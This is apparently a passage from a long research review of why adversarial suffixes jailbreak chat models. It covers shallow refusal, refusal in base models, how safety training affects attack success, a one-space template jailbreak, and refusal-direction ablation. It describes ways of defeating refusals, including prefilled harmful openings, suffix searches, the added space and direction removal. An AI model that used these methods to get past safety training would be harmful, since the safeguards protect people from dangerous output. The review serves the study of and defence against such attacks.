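Fine-tuning experiments also suggest that the opening matters most. Training Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples raised its rate of harmful replies from 1.5% to 87.9% in only six updates, and the model's predictions changed most at the first few tokens. Qi and colleagues repeated this kind of fine-tuning with a strong penalty for changing the first five tokens and a weak one for changing the rest. The final rate of harmful replies was 4.6%, compared with 88.9% without the penalties.

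Newer models have the same weakness. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, report that 25 tokens of a harmful answer reduced refusal rates from nearly 100% to below 10%, including on OpenAI's gpt-oss. Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate fell more slowly, but it was below 25% after 100 tokens. The researchers restored refusals by inserting, in the middle of the reply, the marker that opens the assistant's turn. With this change, Claude Sonnet 4 refused over 95% of the time even after 500 harmful tokens. The models could evidently still recognize a harmful answer, but they had learned to act on this mainly at the start of a turn.

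### Why the change stays near the opening

Qi and colleagues attribute this shallowness to the training data and the reward. People who write example replies don't start giving dangerous instructions and then refuse halfway through. In reinforcement learning, the model is scored on its own replies, and once it reliably refuses at the first word, it almost never produces a harmful opening to penalize. A reply's probability is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it, so training can make a harmful answer very unlikely just by lowering the probability of its first token.

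Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, explain the same pattern through autoregressive consistency. Autoregressive models generate text one token at a time, and autoregressive consistency is their tendency to continue a reply in the direction it has already taken. Formally, a base model has this property on a set of texts if, for every text in the set and every small ε > 0, there is a position after which the model always gives the actual next token a probability above 1 − ε.

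Tokens that a model already predicts well teach it very little. The model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. For a training token y, the gradient of the log loss with respect to that token's score is

p(y) − 1

In refusal training, the gradient pushes up the target token's score (its logit), and its size is one minus the probability the model gave that token. A probability of 0.01 gives a gradient of size 0.99, while a probability of 0.99 gives one of only 0.01. A base model usually gives a low probability to "I cannot" at the start of a reply, so training on that opening produces a large update. The rest of the refusal is easy to predict from the opening, so those tokens change the model very little.

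Lyu and colleagues prove this as a theorem. If the model gives the actual next token a probability above 1 − ε at late positions, the gradient of its predictions there is smaller than C√(2ε), where C limits how quickly the model's scores can change with its parameters. They then show by induction that each training step barely changes the late predictions, so the next step also has little effect there. The result covers supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimization, a common form of preference training.

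The theorem's assumptions are stronger than the evidence for them. It requires a step size that shrinks as the number of steps grows, which limits how far training can move the model. It also assumes the model is nearly certain of the tokens at late positions. Lyu and colleagues measured the probabilities that two Llama base models gave to the tokens of 256 refusals and 256 harmful answers. The probabilities rose sharply after the first few tokens but leveled off at around 0.5. Lyu and colleagues argue that this is high for ordinary prose, which can express the same idea in many ways, and call it a soft version of their assumption. At 0.5 the gradient above still has half its maximum size, so the account explains why late positions change less, but not why they would hardly change.

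Bach and colleagues instead propose that the training signal weakens further into the reply. Early tokens influence every later prediction and so receive gradients from many terms of the loss, while a late token contributes only to its own term. If a training example has a surprising token far into the reply, the update there should be strong under Lyu and colleagues' explanation but weak under Bach and colleagues'.

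Qi and colleagues had already run something close to this test. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 harmful requests. Half the time, the reply began with up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer and then abruptly turned into a refusal. After this training, the divergence from the base model rose sharply at later positions. The attack's success rate fell from 42.1% to 2.8% when it supplied five harmful tokens, and from 57.0% to 4.5% when it supplied 40. This shows that training can easily change the model's behavior at late positions if the examples contain something to learn there, which favors the explanation based on predictable tokens.

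Where an aligned model diverges from an unaligned counterpart also depends on where it decides whether to refuse. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes training a model to assess a conversation before making that decision. The divergence was then spread over the assessment, peaked near the token indicating the decision, and faded afterward.

This pattern also appears outside safety training. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (Wang, Dravid and colleagues, 2026) compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning to solve math problems. The two differed most at the first two tokens of the reply and only slightly after that. Fixing those two tokens raised the accuracy of the base model Olmo-3-7B on one set of problems from 42% to 78%, slightly above the trained version's 75%. The fact that refusal training mostly changes the start of a reply is therefore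 not evidence that it was unusually careless.

### How far shallow refusal explains suffixes

Qi and colleagues explain suffix attacks as a direct consequence of shallow refusal. The search targets an affirmative opening, which refusal training had made unlikely, and after that opening the chat model predicts much as its base model does. The measurements therefore support the earlier arithmetic about affirmative openings. They don't explain how gibberish makes the opening likely, or why some suffixes made chat models output random numbers or Wikipedia sentences.

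Results on the model with deeper refusals suggest that suffixes sometimes do more than change the opening. Suffix attacks on that model succeeded 18.4% of the time on one set of requests, down from 36.5%, and 19.0% on another, down from 65.6%. The success rate of the attack that supplies the opening directly fell further, by over 90%. If a suffix worked only by producing a compliant opening, a model trained to recover from such openings should resist both attacks about equally well. One possible reason for the difference is that the suffix, unlike a supplied opening, stays in the prompt for the whole reply and may keep discouraging refusal after the first sentence.

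Lyu and colleagues describe the attack more generally. At any point in a reply, they compare how strongly the model favors a harmful continuation h over a refusal r:

margin = log p(h | everything so far) − log p(r | everything so far)

On this view, a suffix raises the margin before the reply begins, but the margin can also rise later. When researchers inserted a short harmful passage partway through a refusal, Llama-2-7B-Chat and the chat version of Gemma-2-9B went on to produce harmful content more than 75% of the time. An ordinary user cannot edit a reply in this way, but the result shows that a model can switch from refusing to complying partway through a reply, just as it can switch the other way. Training Llama-2-7B-Chat to resume refusing after such insertions reduced the success rate of suffix attacks from 34.5% to 2.5%.

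### Base models that already refuse

Until 2024, researchers commonly assumed that models learn to refuse only after pretraining. *Base LLMs refuse too* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) tested this on three base models (Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B). They gave each model 100 harmful requests in a simple chat format and counted replies that began with a standard refusal phrase. The base models refused 48% of the requests on average, and their chat versions refused 90%. Both groups refused 3% of harmless requests, so the base models were not refusing at random.

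Qi and colleagues' results are consistent with this. When no opening was supplied for its reply, Llama-2-7B replied harmfully to 68.6% of requests. It refused the other 31.4% or gave a reply that wasn't harmful.

Kissane and colleagues then asked whether the base and chat models refuse by the same mechanism. They estimated a refusal direction by subtracting a model's average activations on harmless requests from its average on harmful ones. Adding this direction to a base model's activations made it refuse over 88% of harmful requests, whether the direction came from the base model or its chat version. In Qwen and Gemma, removing the direction from the base model almost eliminated its refusals. Kissane and colleagues conclude that chat training strengthened a mechanism these two models already had.

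LLaMA 1 was different. Its base model refused about half of the harmful requests, but removing the direction did not stop the refusals. The base model's refusals were short and blunt, while those of its chat version, Vicuna, were long and moralizing. Adding the base model's own direction often produced what Kissane and colleagues call "incompetent refusals", which cite a failure to understand or an inability to help. LLaMA 1 was also a weaker model that sometimes just repeated the request, so its lower general ability may explain some of the difference.

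### Where the early refusals come from

A commenter on the post suspected that the supposed base models had received some safety training before release. Another cited the developers' reports. According to the Gemma 2 report, Google filtered the pretraining data to remove "unwanted or unsafe utterances". According to the Qwen2 report, the developers used earlier Qwen models to write pretraining data and added high-quality instruction data. The commenter thought this was probably also true of Qwen 1.5, the version in the experiment, but nobody in the discussion knew.

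Filtering the pretraining data or adding synthetic conversations to it could produce refusals without any separate refusal training. If developers remove pages on which someone answers a dangerous question, refusals make up a larger share of the remaining replies to such questions. Synthetic conversations may contain refusals. Even unfiltered text collected after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 includes copies of its replies.

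Meta collected LLaMA 1's web text before ChatGPT's release, but the model still refused about half of the requests, so copies of ChatGPT's replies cannot fully explain the refusals. Because of this result, the second commenter later withdrew the original objection, but still thought that filtering and copied chatbot text could explain much of why newer base models refuse so fluently.

A follow-up test used Pythia-12B, a model with no refusal training whose training text is public. It refused 13% of harmful requests. When the prompt began with a short description of a conversation with a helpful and polite artificial intelligence assistant, it refused all of them, although many of the refusals were incompetent. One commenter found no examples of such refusals in Pythia's training text and found it hard to imagine people writing them. Others were not surprised, because human assistants often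 decline improper requests. One added that a base model would probably expect a "henchman" to have fewer scruples.

Later studies confirm that base models refuse, but report widely different refusal rates. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) counted refusal phrases at the start of replies. *SafeEvo* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on a large collection of harmful questions. *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* (2026) tested three models on 200 direct requests.

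| Base model | Harmful requests refused | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 97.5% | *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* |
| Llama-3-8B | 48.0% | Yu and colleagues |
| LLaMA | 47.5% | *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 35.2% | Yu and colleagues |
| Ministral | 29.5% | *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21% | Du and colleagues |
| Mistral-7B | 15.6% | Yu and colleagues |

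The studies used different requests, prompts and definitions of refusal, so small differences between rows mean little. Kissane and colleagues also warn that minor changes to the prompt can greatly affect a base model's refusal rate. But one base model refused 97.5% of harmful requests, as a chat model would. The study that found this suggests that the likely cause is safety filtering or safety examples in pretraining.

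At the other extreme, Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, found little refusal in the base version of OLMo-2 1B, a small open model. After supervised fine-tuning, the model refused nearly all of the 60 harmful requests, and removing a refusal direction had much effect only from that stage on. Later training seems to have supplied nearly all of this model's refusal.

Wang and colleagues show how pretraining data can let a few words control a whole reply. Olmo-3-7B gave harmful replies to 42.4% of unsafe requests when the reply opened with a word of casual agreement, but to 0.2% when the same word came after a period and a blank line. The second format resembles the start of synthetic reasoning in the model's training data, and the model tended to generate reasoning about the request after it, before replying.

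To test whether such effects come from the data, the researchers replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout the last stage of Olmo's pretraining data before training the model on it. When its replies opened with "Chicken", the model answered 37.2% of math problems correctly, compared with 2.4% after training on the unedited data. This shows that an arbitrary word can come to trigger a complex behavior through association alone, but the experiment covered only reasoning, so it does not prove that refusal cues arise in the same way.

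### Is it the same refusal before and after?

Du and colleagues found less continuity between base and chat models than Kissane and colleagues did. In Llama 3.1 8B, the base model's refusal direction had very little similarity to the chat model's. Removing the chat model's own direction cut its refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 1%, but removing the base model's direction cut them only to 95%. Transfer from base to chat was also limited in the same Qwen and Gemma models that Kissane and colleagues had used.

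The two findings are compatible, because Kissane and colleagues' main claim was about transfer from the chat model to the base model, not the reverse. A chat model could use the base model's mechanism and add others. The base model's refusal direction may also be poorly estimated, since a model that refuses only a fifth of the time gives a weak signal. The transfer did work in a version of Llama that had received only supervised fine-tuning. Adding the base model's direction made that version refuse 85% of harmless requests, compared with 8% for the fully trained chat model.

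Yu and colleagues searched three base models for a small set of individual units that would produce refusals on its own while the rest of the network complied. The sets they found contained less than 1% of the candidate units. Removing them ended nearly all refusals and, on another set of requests, raised the rate of harmful compliance from 33–48% to 88–91%. Removing the same number of random units had a much smaller effect.

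This is good evidence that base models contain parts that can produce refusals, but weaker evidence that the search found the parts they normally use to refuse. Unlike random removal, the search explicitly rewarded the remaining network for complying. Repeated searches on the same model also returned sets of parts that overlapped by only 26%. There may be many ways to make a network refuse or comply, just as many suffixes can change its output.

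### What a suffix defeats

These findings make it harder to separate refusals learned in pretraining from those learned in safety fine-tuning. A base model's refusals may imitate human assistants, chatbots or synthetic examples, and some developers now deliberately add safety material to pretraining. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) used this approach to reduce attack success on a base model from 9.89% to as little as 1.01%. Later training makes these refusals more frequent, more uniform and, in some models, dependent on new internal mechanisms. A suffix that stops a chat model from refusing may therefore be overriding a prediction that the base model would also have made.

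The rates suggest that suffixes do not simply restore the base model. On the same 330 requests and with the same judge, the base Llama-2-7B gave harmful replies 68.6% of the time with no attack, while its chat version did so 36.5% of the time under a suffix attack. On average, then, the attack did not fully remove the protection that later training had added. The average could still hide requests where the attack overcame both this protection and the base model's own tendency to refuse, and others where it overcame neither. To find out, researchers would need to test the suffix on requests that the base model itself refuses.

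A more direct experiment would be to run the suffix search on a base model that refuses, such as Pythia, which refuses every request when the prompt describes an assistant. If suffixes removed these refusals as easily as they remove a chat model's, safety fine-tuning could not be the source of the weakness. The imitation bound could still hold, because Pythia might be continuing strange text correctly. Random strings of equally rare tokens would again serve as a control. If only optimized strings removed the refusals, a fault in the predictor would become more likely.

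## The same attack on models with different safety training

Developers have made many chat models from a few base models, using different kinds of safety training. If optimized suffixes exploited only the pretrained language model, chat models made from the same base model should be about equally easy to attack. Published comparisons show large differences between such models, but few of these comparisons vary only the safety training.

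### Preference training and supervised fine-tuning

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2025), in *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*, ran Zou and colleagues' search on 13 open chat models and on several more they trained themselves. Developers had used preference training to make six of the 13 safer, two each from the Gemma, Llama-2 and Starling families. Most of the others had learned to refuse through supervised fine-tuning on example replies.

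The researchers optimized each suffix on 25 varied harmful requests. Llama Guard, a safety classifier, judged the replies. They then calculated

gain = share of harmful replies with the suffix − share without it

and counted negative gains as zero.

The preference-trained models were much harder to break. After 100 steps of the search, the gain was zero on Llama-2-7B-Chat and Starling-7B-β but at least 40 points on five models with supervised fine-tuning. Longer searches often failed too. Three suffixes optimized on Llama-2-13B-Chat had an average gain of 4 points, and two of them produced no harmful replies at all.

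The supervised models had learned to refuse. An earlier version of the study, *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (2024), reports the average rate of harmful replies to five sets of requests without a suffix.

| Model | Safety training | Harmful replies without a suffix |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Preference training | 0.0% |
| Starling-7B-β | Preference training | 1.0% |
| DistilLlama2-7B | Supervised, on replies by Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.2% |
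| Saferpaca-7B | Supervised, on general instructions with added safety examples | 2.1% |
| SelfAlign-7B | Supervised, on examples that a base model wrote under human guidelines | 4.8% |
| Vicuna-7B | Supervised, on replies by larger chat models | 12.0% |
| Koala-7B | Supervised, on replies by larger chat models | 20.4% |

DistilLlama2-7B allows the closest comparison with Llama-2-7B-Chat. Meade and colleagues made it by training the Llama-2-7B base model on conversations in which Llama-2-7B-Chat wrote the replies. The two models use the same template and system prompt, and they refuse plain harmful requests about equally often. Yet 100 steps of search achieved a gain of at least 40 points on DistilLlama2-7B and none on Llama-2-7B-Chat. Both models started from the same base model, so the difference must come from later training.

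DistilLlama2 was trained to imitate another model, Llama-2-7B-Chat, so researchers can test both the imitator and its demonstrator on the same strings, which they couldn't do in the experiments on base models. Suffixes optimized on DistilLlama2 made it comply. But when Meade and colleagues tried suffixes from 21 sources, including DistilLlama2, on Llama-2-7B-Chat, almost none worked. The imitator matched its demonstrator closely on ordinary requests but departed from it after an optimized suffix. The argument about average error allows this, but the context-by-context bound does not, though the imitation training was brief compared with pretraining.

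It is less clear that preference training itself protects a model. Meade and colleagues trained two copies of a 1.3-billion-parameter base model on the same human preference data, one with supervised fine-tuning and the other with direct preference optimization. The search broke both about equally fast, and the final gains were similar. They suspect that the model was too small, or the data too limited, for preference training to work well. Alternatively, the large developers' models may owe their resistance to something else. Several had also been through extensive red-teaming, in which people look for inputs that make a model misbehave.

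A suffix can also have a large effect on a model even when its success rate is low. Suppose that a suffix multiplies the odds of an affirmative opening by 1,000. It would raise a 3% chance of that opening to 97%. But if stronger refusal training has lowered the starting probability to 1 in 100,000, the same suffix raises it only to about 1%. The suffix might exploit the same fault in the pretrained predictor in both cases. So the large effect of safety training on success rates rules out a fault strong enough to overwhelm any refusal training, but not a weaker one.

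Llama-2-Chat's resistance may also have little to do with refusal. In *Talking Nonsense*, Llama-2-Chat was harder than Vicuna to force into writing Wikipedia sentences, not just toxic ones.

Suffixes optimized on the supervised models also worked on requests not used in the search, including requests for hate speech and questions about controversial topics. For four of these models, the average gain was higher on 25 new requests from the original collection than on the 25 used in the search. A suffix that works on almost any subject seems to weaken refusal in general, which favors the refusal explanation.

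Some suffixes also carried meaning. The search on Gemma-7B found one that included the name Yoda and a reference to alphabetical order. With this suffix, Gemma answered one harmful request in Yoda's style and another as an alphabetical list. It evidently treated part of the suffix as an instruction about style, as we would expect if the pretrained language model was processing the strange text as meaningful.

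### Suffixes made for another model

A model that resists suffixes made for other models may still be vulnerable to suffixes made for it. For example, transferred suffixes almost never work on Llama-2-7B-Chat, but Zou and colleagues' search on the model itself found one that worked on most new requests. A transfer test shows whether two models share a weakness, so testing whether a working suffix can feasibly be found for a model requires a fresh search.

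Meade and colleagues made suffixes on the same three combinations of models that Zou and colleagues had used to produce transferable suffixes. The average gain in attack success was close to zero on all six preference-trained models. Some suffixes worked on MPT-7B-Chat, Guanaco-7B and Koala-7B, none of which had preference training for safety. Two other automated attacks, one of which produces readable text, transferred just as inconsistently.

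These results are consistent with the earlier ones. When Meade and colleagues copied the original setup, they obtained similar success rates on the models that both studies tested, and no successes on Llama-2-7B-Chat. They attribute the different conclusion to their wider choice of models. They also reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5, but saw little transfer to GPT-4.

Suffixes did not transfer reliably between Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-2-13B-Chat in either direction, although Meta trained both in much the same way. If suffixes exploited a shared failure of refusal training, these two models should be among the most likely to be vulnerable to the same suffixes. The result fits better with suffixes exploiting faults specific to one network. TRAP supports the same explanation, since it found that suffixes that forced the smaller model to output a number never worked on the larger one. But the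 transfer from 13B to 7B is a poor test, because the suffixes made for the 13B model hardly worked on that model either.

The averages may overstate how much preference training blocks transfer. Transfer also failed on OpenChat-3.5-7B, which had no preference training for safety. Starling's developers started from versions of OpenChat 3.5, so Starling may have inherited its resistance. Gemma and Starling may also resist transfer because they divide text into tokens differently from Vicuna, so a suffix made for Vicuna reaches them as a different sequence of tokens. That explanation does not apply to Llama-2-Chat, which uses the same vocabulary as Vicuna.

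### One added space

Some models stop refusing after a change so small that no search is needed to find it. Lin, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment*, discovered this when they accidentally added a space to the end of the chat template during another experiment. The space came after the marker that opens the assistant's turn, where an ordinary user cannot write, so it was in effect the first character of the reply.

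They tested 11 models on 100 harmful requests and counted every reply without a refusal phrase as harmful. A manual check of 80 replies agreed with this count on 74. The last column below, calculated from their figures, is the rise in harmful replies divided by the share of requests that the model refused without the space.

| Model | Harmful replies, normal template | Harmful replies, added space | Net share of refusals removed |
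|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 3% | 100% | 100% |
| Guanaco-7B | 36% | 100% | 100% |
| Guanaco-13B | 12% | 93% | 92% |
| Vicuna-13B | 1% | 72% | 72% |
| ChatGLM-6B | 8% | 62% | 59% |
| Mistral-7B | 21% | 58% | 47% |
| Falcon-7B | 73% | 84% | 41% |
| MPT-7B | 15% | 21% | 7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0% | 3% | 3% |
| Llama-2-7B | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama-2-13B | 0% | 0% | 0% |

An optimized suffix may work because a search found a rare fault in one network. Nobody chose the space for its effect on any of these networks, so the experiment is a cleaner test of whether refusals generalize. Vicuna's developers built this version from the Llama-2 base models, so the contrast between 100% and 0% again comes from later training.

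Lin and colleagues trace the effect to how software divides text into tokens. The token for an English word usually includes the space before it, so a token for a space alone is rare. When they tokenized 10,000 web passages with each model's vocabulary, the most common token type after a lone space was a number. None of the models normally began its reply to a harmful request with a number, but many did after the added space. A number often starts a list, and a list of steps would comply with the request.

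On this account, the predictor works properly. It continues a lone space as it learned to from its training text, and the refusal training has not taught it to do otherwise. A test on Mistral-7B supports this. Adding the space slightly reduced the model's accuracy on math problems but reduced its refusals far more.

Llama-2-Chat is an exception that supports the explanation. It begins every reply with a space, so it learned to refuse after one. Lin and colleagues then fine-tuned two copies of Vicuna-7B on the same 1,000 general instructions, adding a space token to the examples for one copy. The attack succeeded 99% of the time on the copy trained without the added space and 23% of the time on the copy trained with it. The examples came from LIMA, a dataset that did little to improve safety when Meade and colleagues tried it. The improvement therefore apparently came more from training on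 the format than from further refusal training.

This is strong evidence that refusals can fail to generalize, but an optimized suffix may work differently. Vicuna with the extra training remained vulnerable to other punctuation marks. Across the models, those marks were more likely than a space to produce gibberish, which phrase matching counts as harmful, so some of them may disrupt the predictor. Lin and colleagues also ran the suffix search on Vicuna-7B, limited to one token. The five tokens it selected most often had success rates of 12% to 81%, all lower than the space's. The search favors tokens that produce an affirmative opening, so it can miss one that leads straight into a list.

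### When a model complies without an attack

Adding a space turned a similar share of each model's refusals into harmful replies, 41% for Falcon-7B and 47% for Mistral-7B. The overall rate of harmful replies rose from 73% to 84% on Falcon and from 21% to 58% on Mistral. Neither the final rates nor the gains of 11 and 37 points are a fair comparison of the space's effect, because the models started at such different rates. Falcon originally refused only 27 requests, so it could not have gained more than 27 points.

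The problem is worse for base models, which often answer harmful requests without any attack because answers tend to follow requests in their training text. A 70% success rate would be a serious failure for Llama-2-7B-Chat, but on the base Llama-2-7B it would mean the suffix had achieved almost nothing, since Qi and colleagues measured a rate of 68.6% with no attack.

Correcting for the starting rate does not solve this. If a base model already answers 95 of 100 harmful requests, even an ineffective attack has a raw success rate of 95%, which makes the model look defenseless. But no attack can raise that rate by more than 5 points, so measuring the gain makes the same model look almost immune. The share of refusals removed depends on only five requests, so one changed reply moves it by 20 points. None of these figures measures how much control gibberish has over the model's predictions, which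 is why the useful experiments on base models tried to force specific target texts.

Mo, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *How Trustworthy are Open-Source LLMs?*, partly avoid the problem, although they used malicious demonstrations instead of suffixes. Their prompts contain an invented conversation in which a model has an "internal thought" that it should give an unwanted answer and then gives it, followed by a new question in the same format. They tested models from the Vicuna, MPT, Falcon, Mistral and Llama 2 families on eight kinds of failure, including writing abuse, endorsing stereotypes, agreeing that a wrong sum is right, and choosing a false answer when the correct one is available. Models would not normally refuse several of these tasks, so lacking refusal training would not by itself make a base model fail them.

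Instruction-tuned models were generally more susceptible to this attack, plausibly because a model trained to follow instructions also follows bad examples more readily. Safety fine-tuning made models less susceptible. Larger models tended to be easier to manipulate. The demonstrations are readable, so the result is only indirect evidence about gibberish. But it shows that chat training can have two opposite effects on an attack, which might cancel out and make a base model and its chat version appear equally vulnerable.

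### Safety data in pretraining

Changing the pretraining data can make a base model less compliant. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, trained models of 1.7 billion parameters on text altered to teach safety. They rewrote harmful web pages as educational material, turned the worst pages into conversations in which someone refuses a request, added lessons explaining why certain acts are wrong, and inserted a special warning token into harmful passages. To test the base models, they reworded harmful requests as the beginnings of texts to complete. The ordinary base model produced harmful completions 44% of the time, and the safety-pretrained one 11%.

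Maini and colleagues found that removing harmful text from the pretraining data did not by itself reduce harmful replies. They compared several versions of a model after safety tuning followed by brief training on math problems, which can erode refusals. The version pretrained on unfiltered data gave harmful replies 38.8% of the time, compared with 43.8% for the one pretrained only on the safest text. Adding the rewritten pages lowered the rate to 33.6%, adding the refusal conversations lowered it to 25.1%, and adding the moral lessons lowered it to 20.0%. The researchers suggest that a model that has never encountered harmful material does not learn how to respond to it.

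*Beyond Safe Data* gives another reason why filtering disappoints. The researchers trained a model on text about invented drugs and their effects, where the only forbidden answers named a drug that would cause a given harm. They removed every statement of that kind from the training text but kept statements about side effects. When they supplied the first word of the reply, the model still gave forbidden answers 30.6% of the time, which it had worked out by reversing the side-effect statements. Removing all mention of harmful effects nearly eliminated these answers but also reduced accuracy on harmless questions from 73.5% to 53.9%. Filtered pretraining can therefore leave a model with dangerous abilities that only its refusals prevent it from using.

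After safety tuning, all of Maini and colleagues' models almost always refused plain harmful requests, whichever text they had learned from. But *Beyond Safe Data* found that optimized suffixes easily bypassed the safety-pretrained model's safeguards. The same model was otherwise quick to refuse, and turned down a harmless request for a Japanese travel itinerary in the style of Shakespeare.

They also tested their own method, which inserts a short safety label after every hundred words or so of training text. Each label applies to the passage just before it, and the text ends after any passage labeled unsafe. In later training, the model learns to write these labels as it answers. The researchers attacked four versions of a 1.7-billion-parameter model using two sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and DirectHarm4. They scored the replies with a judge model and by checking for refusal phrases.

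| Where training included safety labels | AdvBench, judged harmful | AdvBench, no refusal phrase | DirectHarm4, judged harmful | DirectHarm4, no refusal phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 35.7% | 33.9% | 21.2% | 89.9% |
| Pretraining only | 60.2% | 68.8% | 22.4% | 89.4% |
| Later training only | 7.4% | 20.6% | 4.9% | 17.2% |
| Both | 1.6% | 3.4% | 2.9% | 7.9% |

This is one of the few experiments that vary pretraining and later training separately. Labels in pretraining alone gave no protection, and on AdvBench the attack succeeded more often than without them. Using labels only in later training cut the rate of harmful replies by more than three quarters on both sets, and adding them to pretraining as well reduced it further. In these models, a suffix's success depends mostly on later training, and safer pretraining helps only if later training makes use of it.

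However, besides strengthening ordinary refusals, the labels make the model check its text throughout the reply, so a suffix that affects only the opening is no longer enough. They also change how a reply begins, so a search for the usual affirmative opening may suit these models less well than the others, which would make them look more resistant than they are.

The protection also varied with how often the labels appeared. In smaller models with labels at both stages, the rate of harmful replies on AdvBench was 0.7% with a label every 100 words, 22.0% with one every 200, 30.7% with one every 300 and 23.8% with one every 1,000. On DirectHarm4, the rates were 4.4%, 29.8%, 24.2% and 6.4%. The most frequent labels worked best on both benchmarks, but the rates did not rise steadily as labels became rarer, which suggests that chance had a considerable influence.

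On DirectHarm4, the model without labels avoided refusal phrases in 89.9% of its replies, but the judge considered only 21.2% harmful. The researchers note that models this small sometimes produce irrelevant or incoherent text instead of refusing or complying. We would expect a malfunctioning predictor to produce incoherent text after a suffix, but small models are often incoherent anyway. Trying the same attack on a larger model, or random strings on this one, would help to show whether the incoherence comes from the suffix or the model's size.

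### Judges, templates and search effort

Success rates from different studies are not directly comparable, because the studies differ in how they judged success as well as in safety training. Meade and colleagues used Llama Guard, and Lin and colleagues used refusal phrases. *Beyond Safe Data* used a judge with lenient instructions that counted any sign of willingness to comply as harmful.

Even within a study, a judge's errors may depend on how a model was trained. In *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration*, Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues (2025) had two people label replies to ten requests from each of 20 systems, many of them versions of Maini and colleagues' models. The two people agreed on 195 of the 200 replies. Among the automated judges, the correlation with the human labels was about 0.98 for ChatGPT-5, 0.79 for the open model GLM-4 and 0.75 for phrase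 matching, and it was negative for gpt-oss. Phrase matching tended to mistake disclaimers in harmless answers for refusals, while small judge models often missed indirect refusals. A training method that changes how a model words its replies could therefore change the measured success rate of an attack without changing how often the model complies.

The models also had different system prompts. Meade and colleagues gave Llama-2-Chat and Starling a long prompt with instructions to avoid harmful content. Vicuna's prompt asked only for helpful, detailed and polite answers, and Gemma had none. These differences may explain part of the gap between Llama-2-Chat and Vicuna, but not the gap between Llama-2-7B-Chat and DistilLlama2, which used the same prompt.

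Search effort is harder to equalize. Meade and colleagues limited most searches to 24 hours, so large models, which run more slowly, generally received fewer steps than small ones. Results also depend on luck. When they repeated another automated attack on Vicuna-7B, the average success rate on the requests used in the search was 33%, compared with a published 95%, and it varied widely among their three suffixes. With only three suffixes per model, small differences are weak evidence that one training method resists attacks better than another. But the attack gained nothing on Llama-2-7B-Chat and at least 40 points on DistilLlama2, a difference that is probably too large to be luck.

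## Measurements inside the model

Researchers who have a model's parameters can record its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes for each prediction. These measurements may show whether a suffix mainly changes the signals linked to refusal or disrupts the network more widely.

### How researchers find a refusal direction

For every token, a language model keeps a list of numbers, often several thousand long, and each layer of the network adds to it. Researchers treat the list as a vector, so a pattern in the activations corresponds to a direction. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, gave chat models 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests. They recorded the activations at the template tokens between the user's message and the reply, and calculated

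r = average activation on harmful requests − average activation on harmless requests

This gives one candidate for each pair of layer and template token. They tested the candidates on another 32 requests of each kind and kept the one that controlled refusal best while changing the model's other behavior least.

A difference between averages shows only that the direction goes with harmful requests. To test whether it causes refusal, Arditi and colleagues changed the activations while the model was running. Let r̂ be r scaled to a length of 1. For any activation x, the two changes are

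removal: x′ = x − (x · r̂) r̂

addition: x′ = x + r

Suppose activations had only two numbers, averaging (5, 2) on harmful requests and (1, 2) on harmless ones. The refusal direction would be the difference between these averages, (4, 0). Removing the component along this direction from an activation of (6, 3) leaves (0, 3). Adding the direction to a harmless request's activation of (1, 3) gives (5, 3), which looks like the activation for a harmful request.

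The researchers tested 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Removing the direction made the models answer harmful requests that they normally refused, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. With the direction added, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Removing the direction did little damage to other abilities. Llama-2-70B, for example, scored 63.1% on a broad knowledge exam with the direction removed and 63.0% with it intact.

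So refusal in these models depends on something that researchers can switch off while changing little else. The name "refusal direction" describes the direction's effect, and Arditi and colleagues note that the direction could represent "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal itself.

### One suffix in one small model

Arditi and colleagues then measured how an optimized suffix affects the model's activations along this direction. They used Qwen 1.8B Chat, one suffix that worked on many requests, and 128 harmful requests that the model refused. They ran each request alone, with the optimized suffix, and with a new random suffix of the same length. At the last token before the reply, they measured the cosine similarity between the activations and the refusal direction. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular.

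The similarity was high for the plain requests and stayed high with random suffixes. With the optimized suffix, it fell to about the level measured on 128 harmless requests.

In this model, suffixes selected by a search weakened the refusal signal, but random suffixes did not. This rules out the simplest versions of two explanations. One is that refusal training fails on any request followed by junk, and the other is that any off-distribution input makes the predictor malfunction.

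To find the cause of the drop, the researchers also examined attention heads, the parts of an attention layer that separately select earlier tokens to draw information from. They picked the eight heads that contributed most to the refusal direction on harmful requests. With the optimized suffix, these heads contributed much less, and their attention moved from the request to the suffix.

Arditi and colleagues tested one suffix on one 1.8-billion-parameter model, which is a narrow basis for a general account, and they do not claim to have a full one. They also tracked only one direction, so the experiment could not show whether the rest of the activations stayed normal. They note that their result conflicts with an earlier study of model representations, also led by Andy Zou, which found that suffixes did not much change a model's representation of harmfulness. Both results can be right if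 the model represents harmfulness and refusal separately, because it could then still represent a request as harmful without refusing it.

A suffix may also do more than suppress this direction. If suppression were its only effect, removing the direction completely should work at least as well. Arditi and colleagues compared the two methods on the same harmful requests, using each model's default system prompt and a separate suffix for each request.

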